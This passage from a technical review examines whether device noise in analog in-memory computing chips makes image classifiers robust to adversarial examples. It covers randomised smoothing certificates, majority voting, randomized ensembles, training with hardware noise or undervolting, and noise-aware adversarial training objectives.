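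However, the original label is no longer correct for some of the altered sentences. In one example, the first sentence asks whether someone wants to see historic sights and tour museums and art galleries. The second asks almost the same thing, so the correct answer is that the first implies the second. The attacked version of the first sentence begins "Dodo want go see see sights" and mentions neither museums nor galleries, yet its BERTScore is still 0.89. A model that changes its answer here may be right, but the change still counts as an error in the success rate. For the image attacks, the team inspected examples by hand and excluded settings that changed the correct label. Without an equally strict check on the sentences, a lower success rate could partly mean that the noisy model was less sensitive to real changes in meaning.

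## When noise during inference gives real robustness

Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging over repeated runs of their chip, so its advantage might shrink against an attacker who averaged this way. But even an attacker who averaged perfectly, and so knew the probability of every answer the chip could give to any image, could not know the noise in the run that will classify the finished adversarial image. This uncertainty can still protect a network, but how much depends on how the system turns noisy runs into an answer and where the noise enters the computation.

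### One run or a vote

With fresh noise on each run, a network has some probability *p* of giving the correct class in a single run, and an attack lowers *p*. A system that runs the image many times and returns the most frequent class is almost always right if the correct class is the most probable one, and almost always wrong otherwise.

Voting can therefore help either the defender or the attacker. If two classes compete and the best attack lowers *p* to 0.55, one run is right 55% of the time and a vote over many runs is nearly always right. If the attack lowers *p* to 0.45, one run is still right 45% of the time, but the vote is nearly always wrong.

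Robustness also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) scores a random classifier by its average error, but mentions other work in which the attacker gets several independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. If *p* is 0.9, ten runs contain at least one error 65% of the time, even if nobody has altered the image. An attacker who can resubmit an image as often as they like therefore gets around most of the protection of a single noisy run. A vote prevents this as long as *p* stays well above one half.

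### The randomised smoothing guarantee

For one kind of noise, a theorem limits how far any attack can lower *p*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier *f* and add Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big).$$

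Suppose *f* gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of *g*. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the other classes share at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

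The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from a given change δ. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even this classifier gives the top class with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This expression also applies to a system that answers after a single run. The table continues the example and includes a vote of 25 runs for comparison. It assumes the worst case, in which all wrong runs give the same class.

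| Length of the change | One run correct, at least | Vote of 25 runs correct, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | above 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The guarantee holds however well the attacker averages, because it does not depend on how they found the change. It is also the best possible guarantee without further knowledge of *f*. But a certificate does not prove that the noise added any robustness. Cohen and colleagues show that if *f* is linear, *g* is the same classifier as *f*, and the certified radius is the distance to *f*'s existing boundary.

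### What the guarantee is worth and what it costs

A radius of 0.32 is small when converted to the per-value budgets used elsewhere. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a change with an L2 length of 55.4ε, so a radius of 0.32 guarantees safety only up to about 1.5/255 per value. A budget of 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74. To reach that with noise of standard deviation 0.25, the network could make at most about two errors in a trillion runs, too few to confirm by testing. With a standard deviation of 1.0, a top-class probability of 0.96 would be enough, but the standard deviation would equal the whole range from black to white.

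The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the loss in accuracy. The last column converts each radius into a perturbation budget for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Correct with a certificate | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed budget per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
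| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

The classifier was a ResNet-50. The digital ResNet-50 in the tests of Rasch and colleagues, which had no such noise, was 76.1% accurate.

The other drawback is that a tester has to run the network many times to estimate $p_A$, because nobody can calculate it for a neural network. If 90 of 100 runs agree, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above about 0.775, and the certified radius falls from 0.32 to 0.19. If 9,000 of 10,000 runs agree, the radius is 0.31. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. At the 12 milliseconds per run estimated earlier for a small ResNet on the phase-change chip, 100,000 runs would take 20 minutes.

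A deployed system can vote over fewer runs if it doesn't need a certificate for every image. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, a vote of 100 runs took 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy. The voting procedure abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force it to abstain by bringing two classes close to a tie. On an analog chip, a vote of 100 runs uses about 100 times the energy of a single run.

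### Noise that enters after the first layer

The theorem allows *f* to be random, so anyone can add Gaussian noise to an image digitally, run the image on an analog chip and obtain a certificate. The chip can make any kind of error, provided that the errors are independent from run to run and their distribution stays the same. But the guarantee comes from the digital noise, so a digital processor could provide it just as well.

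The chip's own noise can certify robustness only if it blurs the attacker's change somewhere inside the network. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) showed how noise can do this. Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise after one of the layers and averages the output scores over many runs. Differential privacy adds noise to a database query so that changing one record barely alters the probabilities of the results. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Any later computation on the noisy values preserves this limit on how much the probabilities can change, so the rest of the network can take any form.

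With the tighter formula of Cohen and colleagues, the argument takes two steps. Let the first layer compute *Wx*, and let the hardware add independent Gaussian noise of deviation σ to every output. A change δ in the image moves the layer's output by *Wδ*, whose length is at most ‖W‖ times the length of δ, where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The smoothing theorem applies to the rest of the network, whose input is now the noisy output, so the certified radius for the image is

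$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2\,\|W\|}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

In the earlier example, a first layer with a norm of 2 would halve the radius to 0.16, or about 0.7/255 per value on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the weights does not enlarge the radius, since only the ratio of noise to norm counts. Reducing a chip's noise therefore reduces the radius too.

No connection may carry the image around the noisy layer, because later layers would then receive the attacker's change without noise. An ordinary ResNet meets this condition if the noise comes right after its first convolution, since its shortcut connections start later. The formula still holds if converters round the noisy outputs or later layers add fresh noise, because both happen after the first noise is added. Errors before that noise do affect the formula, so if wire resistance alters the first layer's response, the formula must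 use the largest stretch of the real circuit rather than of the trained matrix.

The noise must also be strong in every direction. If errors at different outputs are correlated, or some columns are quieter than others, an attacker can choose a change that moves the output where there is least noise. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the ratio σ/‖W‖ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\|\Sigma^{-1/2}W\|},$$

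and a single quiet direction can make this very small.

The output noise in the chip model of Lammie and colleagues has almost the right form because it is Gaussian, independent of the input and drawn anew each time. But part of it represents predictable circuit effects such as wire resistance, so a certificate calculated from the model would apply only to the model. Certifying the chip would require measuring how much of the output error changes from one read to the next, and in which directions.

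### Weight noise, fixed noise and drift

Fresh weight noise does not meet the condition that noise be independent of the input. If each weight has an independent error with standard deviation *s*, a column's output error has standard deviation *s*‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. An entirely black image patch has length zero and produces no such noise, so an attacker who perturbs dark areas faces very little of it.

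Changing the image also changes the amount of noise, and a guarantee has to hold even if later layers can detect this. Raising every value of a mid-grey image by 1.3/255 makes the weight noise about 1% stronger. That is too small to notice in one output, but a first layer with 64 channels has 65,536 outputs on a CIFAR-10 image. Across all of them, the change in noise strength alone gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of about 6.6, compared with 0.82 at the edge of the certified radius in the smoothing example. A real network probably would not react to this difference, but the theorem's worst-case reasoning cannot rule it out.

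A weaker certificate might still be possible. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee to other kinds of noise. The general form needs a measure of distance between the noise distributions for two inputs and a rule that converts the top-class probability into an allowed distance. For some device noise, the allowed change would be zero. For example, if the only noise were random telegraph noise that jumps between two levels, even a tiny shift of both levels would be visible in every read.

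Fixed noise becomes part of *f*, so it cannot smooth it. A certificate based on other noise is still possible, but it requires estimating $p_A$ separately on every chip.

A vote over several arrays could use fixed noise instead of fresh noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one with about the same performance, by drawing several noise samples in advance and reusing them for every majority vote. An analog designer could do something similar by programming the same network onto several arrays, each with its own programming errors. But the paper's method fixes noise in the input, and programming errors are noise in the weights, so the vote would have no smoothing certificate.

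Drift changes the probabilities over time, so a value of $p_A$ measured on Monday does not certify the chip on Friday. Slow noise also causes a problem during the measurement, because it correlates the runs and the confidence limits are valid only for independent runs. This correlation also limits how much voting across runs can help, just as it limits how much an attacker can gain by averaging over them.

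There appear to be few or no published robustness certificates based on the noise of memristors or phase-change devices. Lammie et al. and Roy et al. report attacks that failed, which is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate.

### Can one random answer beat a fixed one?

Smoothing removes randomness from the answer by voting over many runs. A chip that answers after one run keeps the randomness, and theorists have long disagreed about whether that helps. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that a classifier doesn't need randomness to achieve the lowest error when there is no attack, so any benefit must come from the attacker's uncertainty.

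Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that randomization gives real robustness. They model attack and defence as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. For any deterministic classifier, they construct a second one that resists the best attack on the first, and show that choosing between the two at random lowers the risk. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training and 6.5 on average against the random mixture. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Without an attack, the mixture had 80% accuracy and the single network 83%.

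The measured gain disappeared under a later attack by Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022). Their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, shows that the original attack averaged the wrong quantity. Pinot and colleagues had calculated the expected loss over both networks exactly, but a higher expected loss does not always mean a higher error rate. Suppose that one network fails if the image moves 0.9 to the left, the other fails if it moves 0.9 downwards, and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. Moving it straight left or straight down fools one network, so the system fails half the time. The averaged gradient points diagonally, which moves the image only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead targets the networks one after another and keeps a change only if it does not raise the average accuracy. Under this attack, the mixture did worse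 than a single adversarially trained network on all five architectures in their comparison.

The problem is probably smaller for a noisy chip, because two noise draws of one network are far more alike than two separately trained networks. Still, an attacker who averages perfectly over the noise should check the error rate as well as the loss.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact condition for when randomness helps. Applied to a chip, their result compares fresh noise with the same noise frozen at one draw ξ:

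$$R_{\text{fresh}} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[R_{\xi}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

Here $R_\xi$ is the error rate under the best attack when the attacker knows the frozen draw. The matching penny gap π is the share of draws the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change fools at once. If the attacker could fool 60% of the draws for an image individually but at most 45% with any one change, the gap for that image is 0.15.

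So the benefit of redrawing the noise equals the average gap. Fixed and fresh noise protected equally well in the simulations of Lammie and colleagues, so the gap there was close to zero if the team made and tested its fixed-noise attacks on the same draw. The gap is also zero when the noise only moves a decision boundary back and forth without changing its shape, because the input change that fools the most resistant draw fools the others too. Noise added to the final score of a two-class network moves the boundary in this way.

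Hardware-aware training should shrink the gap further, since its goal is a network that gives the same answer under every draw of the noise. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes the same conflict for random changes to the input, where the defence becomes less effective as the model learns to ignore the randomness.

### What averaging does for the defender

For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that some deterministic rule is always at least as robust as a single run of the noisy network. The rule returns one class if the network gives it in more than a threshold share of runs, and the other class otherwise. The result covers weight noise as well as input noise. But the best threshold need not be one half, so an ordinary majority vote has no such guarantee.

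Averaging classifiers' output scores can even reduce robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), constructs two classifiers that are less robust with their scores averaged than either one is alone. It also shows that choosing randomly among classifiers is never less robust than using the worst of them.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, study systems that average several runs before they answer. They find that more runs strengthen the attacker but that the number of runs in the defender's average hardly matters. A linear network shows why. Let *m* be the lead of the correct class, μ the mean gradient of that lead and *v* the total variance of the gradient in one run. If the attacker averages *n* runs and takes one step, the length needed to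 reach the boundary is on average about

$$\frac{m}{\|\mu\|}\sqrt{1 + \frac{v}{n\|\mu\|^2}} .$$

When *v* = 8‖μ‖², an attacker with one run needs a change three times as long as an attacker who knows μ exactly would need. With 8 runs the factor is 1.41, and with 100 it is 1.04. The factor does not depend on how many runs the defender averages. More runs bring the defender's gradient closer to the attacker's direction, which helps the attack, but they also shorten that gradient, and the two effects cancel.

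Däubener and Fischer point out that even if the attacker averages perfectly, an angle remains between the attack and the gradient of the final draw, and they count this angle as protection. In the linear case, the angle doesn't weaken the attack on average. It measures how much better the attacker could do by knowing the final draw, not how much more robust the network is than one without noise. With perfect averaging, the distance the attacker must move the input falls to the lead divided by the size of the mean gradient, *m*/‖μ‖, so the noise helps only if it has increased the lead or made the mean gradient smaller.

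Averaging can improve a classifier in this way. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift an image by a few pixels in every direction, compute the network's internal features for each copy, then align and average them. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.37% to 55.17%. When the attacker knew every shift and used all the gradients, accuracy was 52.39%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. Lao and colleagues do not report accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack package when the attacker has the same knowledge. The shifts are also quite different from device noise, since they move the whole image without changing its content.

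### More than two classes

The proof that a deterministic classifier can match a random one fails with three or more classes. Suppose there are three images, of a cat, a dog and a horse. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same in-between image, but can't turn all three into the same image. A deterministic classifier has to pick one label for each in-between image. If it picks "cat" in both cases that involve the cat, the cat is always classified correctly, but the attacker can cause errors on the dog and the horse. No other choice protects more than one animal from attack, so the error rate is at least two thirds. A classifier that picks between the two possible labels at random, with equal probability, is wrong only half the time.

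*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases. It gives three conditions that the data must meet for randomness to lower the best achievable risk, and constructs several datasets on which randomness lowers that risk significantly. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have more than two classes, so the two-class theorem does not rule out a benefit from randomness on them.

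A chip would get this benefit only if its noise split the answers nearly evenly on the right in-between images and left them stable elsewhere. The hardware fixes the size and shape of device noise, and no study has shown that this noise produces such a pattern. A majority vote would remove the benefit, because it turns the random answers back into a fixed label.

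## Training with hardware noise but without adversarial examples

The simulated errors in hardware-aware training affect the weights a network learns, and the network keeps those weights even if it later runs on a processor without noise. Training with noise could therefore make a network harder to attack, and an attacker could not remove this gain by averaging out the noise, because the gain would be in the weights.

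### A penalty on curvature

Suppose training adds an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation *s* to every weight. For small errors ξ, the loss *L* at the disturbed weights is approximately

$$L(\theta+\xi) \approx L(\theta) + \xi^{\top}\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top} H\, \xi ,$$

where the Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Averaging over the errors removes the middle term, because the errors have mean zero. In the last term, products of two different errors also average to zero, and each squared error averages to *s*². This leaves

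$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,L(\theta+\xi) \approx L(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2} .$$

Training with weight noise is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on curvature. Suppose two solutions have the same loss of 0.10, but the loss has a total curvature of 2 around the first and 200 around the second. With *s* = 0.05, the penalty is 0.0025 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training will favour the first. A solution with low curvature around it is called a flat minimum.

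One of the flatness measures in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) is the loss convolved with a Gaussian over the weights. This equals the expected loss under Gaussian weight errors, so hardware-aware training minimises it directly. *Network Insensitivity to Parameter Noise via Parameter Attack During Training* goes further by attacking the weights during training, to prepare networks for hardware whose parameters vary, and reports flatter minima.

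### Flat in the weights, but not necessarily robust to changed inputs

Tolerance of weight errors may also help against changed inputs. Let the first layer compute *y* = *Wx*, and let *g* be the gradient of an output score with respect to *y*. To first order, errors in *W* change the score by a random amount with standard deviation *s*‖x‖‖g‖, while a change to the input moves the score at a rate given by the gradient *W*ᵀ*g*. Both effects shrink if the later layers react less strongly to *y*, because *g* is then smaller. But *W* appears only in the second expression, so noise in the first layer does not directly discourage a *W* that passes on an attacker's change efficiently.

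A linear classifier can tolerate more weight noise than another and still be easier to attack. Suppose an image has 100 values of 0.1 and 2,972 values of 0.01, and a positive weighted sum means the correct class. Classifier A gives the large values a weight of 1 and the small values a weight of 0, so its sum is 10. Classifier B gives every value a weight of 1, so its sum is 39.7. If all weights have errors of the same size, the noise in the sum depends only on the image and is equal for both classifiers, so B tolerates about four times as much weight noise as A. But an attacker who lowers every value equally needs a change of 0.1, or 25.5/255, to bring A to its decision boundary, and only 0.013, or 3.3/255, for B, which is nearly eight times smaller.

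Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the curvature in both layers. It doesn't change any output, so the network is exactly as easy to attack as before. Noise that scales with the largest weight in each layer, which Joshi and colleagues used in training, avoids this particular problem.

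*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a similar example for a flatness measure based on the last layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the measure arbitrarily large. In one of Opazo's tests, a robustness certificate derived from the measure underestimated the increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that shifts the weights at each step in a harmful direction rather than a random one. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM improves adversarial robustness without adversarial examples and without reducing ordinary accuracy. The paper's explanation is that disturbing the weights leads the network to rely on features that are harder to attack, which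 is the opposite of what classifier B does.

Work on adversarially trained networks suggests that flatness of the ordinary loss may be the wrong target. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that robustness on new images correlates with flatness of the robust loss (the loss on attacked images). Noise-only training never computes that loss. Even a flat robust loss is not enough, since in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) the network with the flattest loss was not the most robust on test images.

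### Switching the noise off

An experiment can separate the effects of noise during training and noise during inference by comparing two networks with the same architecture, data and amount of training, only one of which was trained with noise. Both networks run in exact digital arithmetic, and the attacker computes exact gradients for each. If the noise-trained network still resists attacks better, the difference can't come from randomness during inference or from a mismatch between the attacker's model and the hardware.

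The gradients can still mislead the attacker. Training with noise encourages the network to give the correct class a large lead in output score, because a larger lead survives more noise. Once the lead exceeds about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its contribution to the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, then disappears, and PGD follows a less accurate direction. Multiplying any network's output scores by 100 would cause the same problem without changing its decisions. An attacker can avoid it by directly reducing the correct class's lead instead of maximising the cross-entropy. Square is also a more reliable check here than on a noisy chip, because no noise corrupts its comparisons.

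Lammie and colleagues came close to this experiment when they attacked their original and hardware-aware networks in software. PGD, Square and OnePixel all succeeded less often on the hardware-aware network. Square and OnePixel use no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot fully explain the lower success rates.

The scoring problem that complicates their chip results is small here, because the two networks had nearly the same accuracy without attack. If an attack succeeds on half of the original network's correct images, the hardware-aware network has the same accuracy under attack at a success rate of 49.6%. The hardware-aware network started from the trained original and received further training with noise. The experiment did not include a third network with the same further training but no noise, which would show how much of the gain came from the noise.

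### Training with stuck memristors

*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, by Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, makes the most direct claim about this kind of training. They simulated a small network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units, 10 outputs and about 25,400 weights. It classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In the simulations, 10% or 20% of the memristors had a fault that kept them stuck in the off state, at their lowest conductance, however they were programmed.

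These faults are much harsher than programming noise. If a weight's value is held by one device and that device gets stuck, the weight drops to about zero. With a fault probability *p*, the error in a weight *w* has a standard deviation of |w|√(p(1−p)), which is 30% of the weight when *p* is 10% and 40% when *p* is 20%. By comparison, Lammie and colleagues trained with errors of 8%. Stuck devices also shrink the weights on average, so the first-order term in the expansion no longer averages to zero, and the curvature formula only roughly describes what the training does.

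Joksas and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget along the sign of the gradient. They always computed this step on the ideal model, without stuck devices, so hardware errors did not disturb the attacker's gradient. However, networks with faults were tested on images made for a slightly different network. FGSM is also weaker than PGD because it takes only one step, so the measured robustness is an upper limit.

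The team reports that robustness improved significantly. Part of this improvement may come from tolerance of the faults themselves. A network trained without faults usually loses accuracy when devices get stuck, even on unaltered images, so it starts at a disadvantage when tested on attacked images. Comparing the two networks on ideal hardware would remove this effect, and attacking them there with PGD would complete the noise-off experiment.

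Joksas and colleagues also trained networks for one fault rate and tested them at another. They report in the published abstract that robustness improved significantly "even with limited knowledge" of the non-idealities at test time. This makes it less likely that the training only prepared the networks for one fault rate, and fits better with a general effect on the weights. This robustness is also useful in practice because manufacturers rarely know a chip's exact fault rate before producing it.

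### Noise measured on prototype chips

Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, trained with noise measured on real resistive-memory chips instead of an assumed distribution. Each column of their chip adds 64 products, each +1 or −1, and a converter reduces the sum to one of eight levels. The team made 128,000 measurements with random inputs and recorded how often each true sum produced each level. During training, they replaced each sum with a level drawn at random according to the frequencies recorded for that sum. The errors had a standard deviation of about 2.36, and neighbouring levels are 3 to 6 apart, so a sum often landed on the wrong level.

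Training with hardware noise improved accuracy when there was no attack. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three levels of precision. The last three columns give the results with the measured chip noise applied during inference.

| Precision of weights and activations | Software, no noise | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian weight noise | Training with measured noise |
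|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 89.24% | 82.60% | 85.26% | 87.24% |
| 2 bits | 90.24% | 81.26% | 85.48% | 87.89% |
| 4 bits | 92.81% | 79.26% | 86.92% | 90.90% |

Cherupally and colleagues attacked the target network by training a full-precision substitute to imitate it, running PGD on the substitute and giving the resulting images to the target. Accuracy under this attack rose by up to about 6 points with noise in both training and inference. They did not test with the noise off, so the results don't show whether the weights or the random converter outputs were responsible. If the baseline network also ran with chip noise, it would have started 5 to 12 points behind on unaltered images, according to the table, and the gain under attack might reflect only that difference.

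The team chose a black-box attack because the converter's rounding obscures the gradients. But they had already trained the network with an approximate gradient through the converter, and an attacker could use the same gradient for BPDA, averaging it over several draws from the noise table. Until someone runs that attack, the 6 points are evidence only of resistance to images transferred from another network.

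Noise-tolerant training does not always improve robustness, even in simulation. Lv and colleagues found that it reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. It also did so on MNIST, but by only 1.08 points.

### An undervolted graphics processor

The experiment that most cleanly separates training noise from inference noise used digital hardware. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) lowered the supply voltage of a graphics processor during training. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so signals sometimes miss the next clock tick and the processor calculates a wrong bit. Training used the lowest voltage that kept the system stable, and testing used the normal voltage. The finished network was deterministic, and the attacker knew all of its weights.

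Omidi and colleagues trained three image classifiers, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each at normal and at reduced voltage, with the same random seeds and starting weights. Reducing the voltage from 1.031 volts to 0.806 or 0.837 volts cut power use by 34% to 39%. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 100 steps of size 0.007, and raised the limit on perturbation size until accuracy approached zero. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate at every limit where either version still had accuracy above zero, and the gap widened as the limit rose. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest of the three.

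Exact gradients and a deterministic network rule out the main ways hardware noise can mislead an attacker. Accuracy also fell to nearly zero at large budgets, as it should when PGD is working. But the study used only PGD, so it could have missed a partial gradient problem, such as the one caused by large score gaps. Adding Square and a version of PGD that targets the score gap would be simple.

It is harder to explain why such small faults would have this effect. When Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times, nearly all the wrong bits were in the mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits, and mostly among its less significant bits. A trained network was about equally accurate at both voltages. The curvature penalty grows with the square of the noise, so errors a hundred times smaller than the 8% of Lammie and colleagues would produce a penalty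 only one ten-thousandth as large. Omidi and colleagues suggest that the faults may favour flatter minima, but do not measure flatness.

The faults also affect the gradient calculation and the weight update as well as the forward pass, whereas the hardware-aware training of Joshi and colleagues disturbs only the forward pass. A fault in the gradient changes the path of training rather than acting as a simple penalty on the loss. So the experiment is useful for testing whether training with random hardware errors can produce a more robust network, but it is a poor test of the curvature explanation.

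Ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference, even with the same seed, because a tiny arithmetic error early in training can lead to quite different final weights. Three networks were each trained with ordinary and adversarial training, giving at least six comparisons, and undervolting did better in all of them. If each result were a coin toss, that would happen one time in 64, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the direction of the effect. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study does not report how much the results vary between repeated runs. Omidi and colleagues call the results preliminary and describe them as a first step, not a complete defence.

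### How the gains compare with adversarial training

Adversarial training produces much larger gains than these studies have established for noise alone. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced Roy and colleagues' ordinary network to almost zero accuracy at a budget of 2/255, while the adversarially trained networks of Pinot and colleagues and Lao and colleagues kept 42% and 46% accuracy under PGD. The networks differ, but adversarial training evidently adds tens of percentage points.

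None of the noise-only studies reports a comparable number. Lammie and colleagues give success rates instead of robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and Joksas and colleagues use a single-step attack. Omidi and colleagues use a stronger attack but show the results only as curves. Cherupally and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. In their work, noise alone added up to 6 points, and noise together with adversarial training added up to 25. Both figures come from the same kind of transfer attack, so they may overstate the gain against a white-box attacker.

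Training with noise takes much less computation than adversarial training, because it adds little more than a random draw to each forward pass, while adversarial training has to run an attack before every weight update. The network can also lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The hardware-aware network of Lammie and colleagues lost 0.62 points, and the manufacturer of an analog chip would probably accept that loss anyway to make the network work on the hardware.

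## Adversarial training for noisy analog hardware

A designer can combine hardware-aware training, which perturbs the weights, with adversarial training, which perturbs the images, by attacking each training image on a network with simulated device errors. The designer must decide how much the simulated attacker knows about those errors. Two earlier noise-based defences for digital networks suggest that this choice matters a great deal.

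### What the attacker knows about the noise

Let ξ stand for the device errors and δ for a change to the image within the budget. An attacker who must choose δ before the chip draws its noise can at best maximise the expected loss. Training against this attacker gives the expected-loss objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, L(\theta+\xi,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

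An attacker who sees the noise first can fit the change to it, which gives the known-noise objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta+\xi,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

For the same weights, the known-noise loss is never smaller. Take any permitted change δ. For every draw ξ, the loss at δ is at most the largest loss that any permitted change δ′ could cause under that draw. Averaging both sides over the draws gives

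$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, L(\theta+\xi, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi} \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta+\xi, x+\delta', y).$$

The right side does not depend on δ, so the inequality also holds for the δ that makes the left side largest.

Suppose there are two equally likely draws and two possible changes. One change causes a loss of 2.0 under the first draw and 0.2 under the second, and the other does the reverse. An attacker who has to choose in advance gets an expected loss of 1.1 with either change, while one who sees the draw first can always get 2.0. The difference of 0.9 is the matching penny gap of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, measured in loss instead of errors.

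The expected-loss objective suits fresh noise, which nobody can see in advance. The known-noise objective suits fixed noise if the attacker has measured the chip. A real chip has both, so with φ for the fixed noise and ξ for the fresh noise, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\varphi} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, L(\theta+\varphi+\xi,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

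If the attacker has never had access to the chip, the average over φ moves inside the maximum. Systematic error does not have to be averaged over, because a circuit model can include it directly in *L*.

### The training loop

One update of the weights against an attacker who has measured the chip goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and draw the fixed noise of one simulated chip.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
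3. Draw fresh noise, run the noisy network on the images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Do this for *n* draws and average the gradients.
4. Move every pixel one step along the sign of the average and clip it to the budget. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken *K* steps.
5. Draw fresh noise again, compute the loss on the attacked images and use its gradient to update the clean weights.

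This takes about *nK* + 1 gradient computations per update. With ten attack steps, that is 11 for one draw per step and 101 for ten draws, so it is tempting to use just one.

The choice of draws also determines which attacker the network learns to resist:

| Noise during the attack | Noise in the weight update | Attacker the training simulates |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, kept throughout | The same draw | Knows the noise exactly |
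| New draws at every step | Another new draw | Targets the average over the noise |
| One draw, kept throughout | A new draw | Has measured a different chip |
| None | A new draw | Ignores the hardware |

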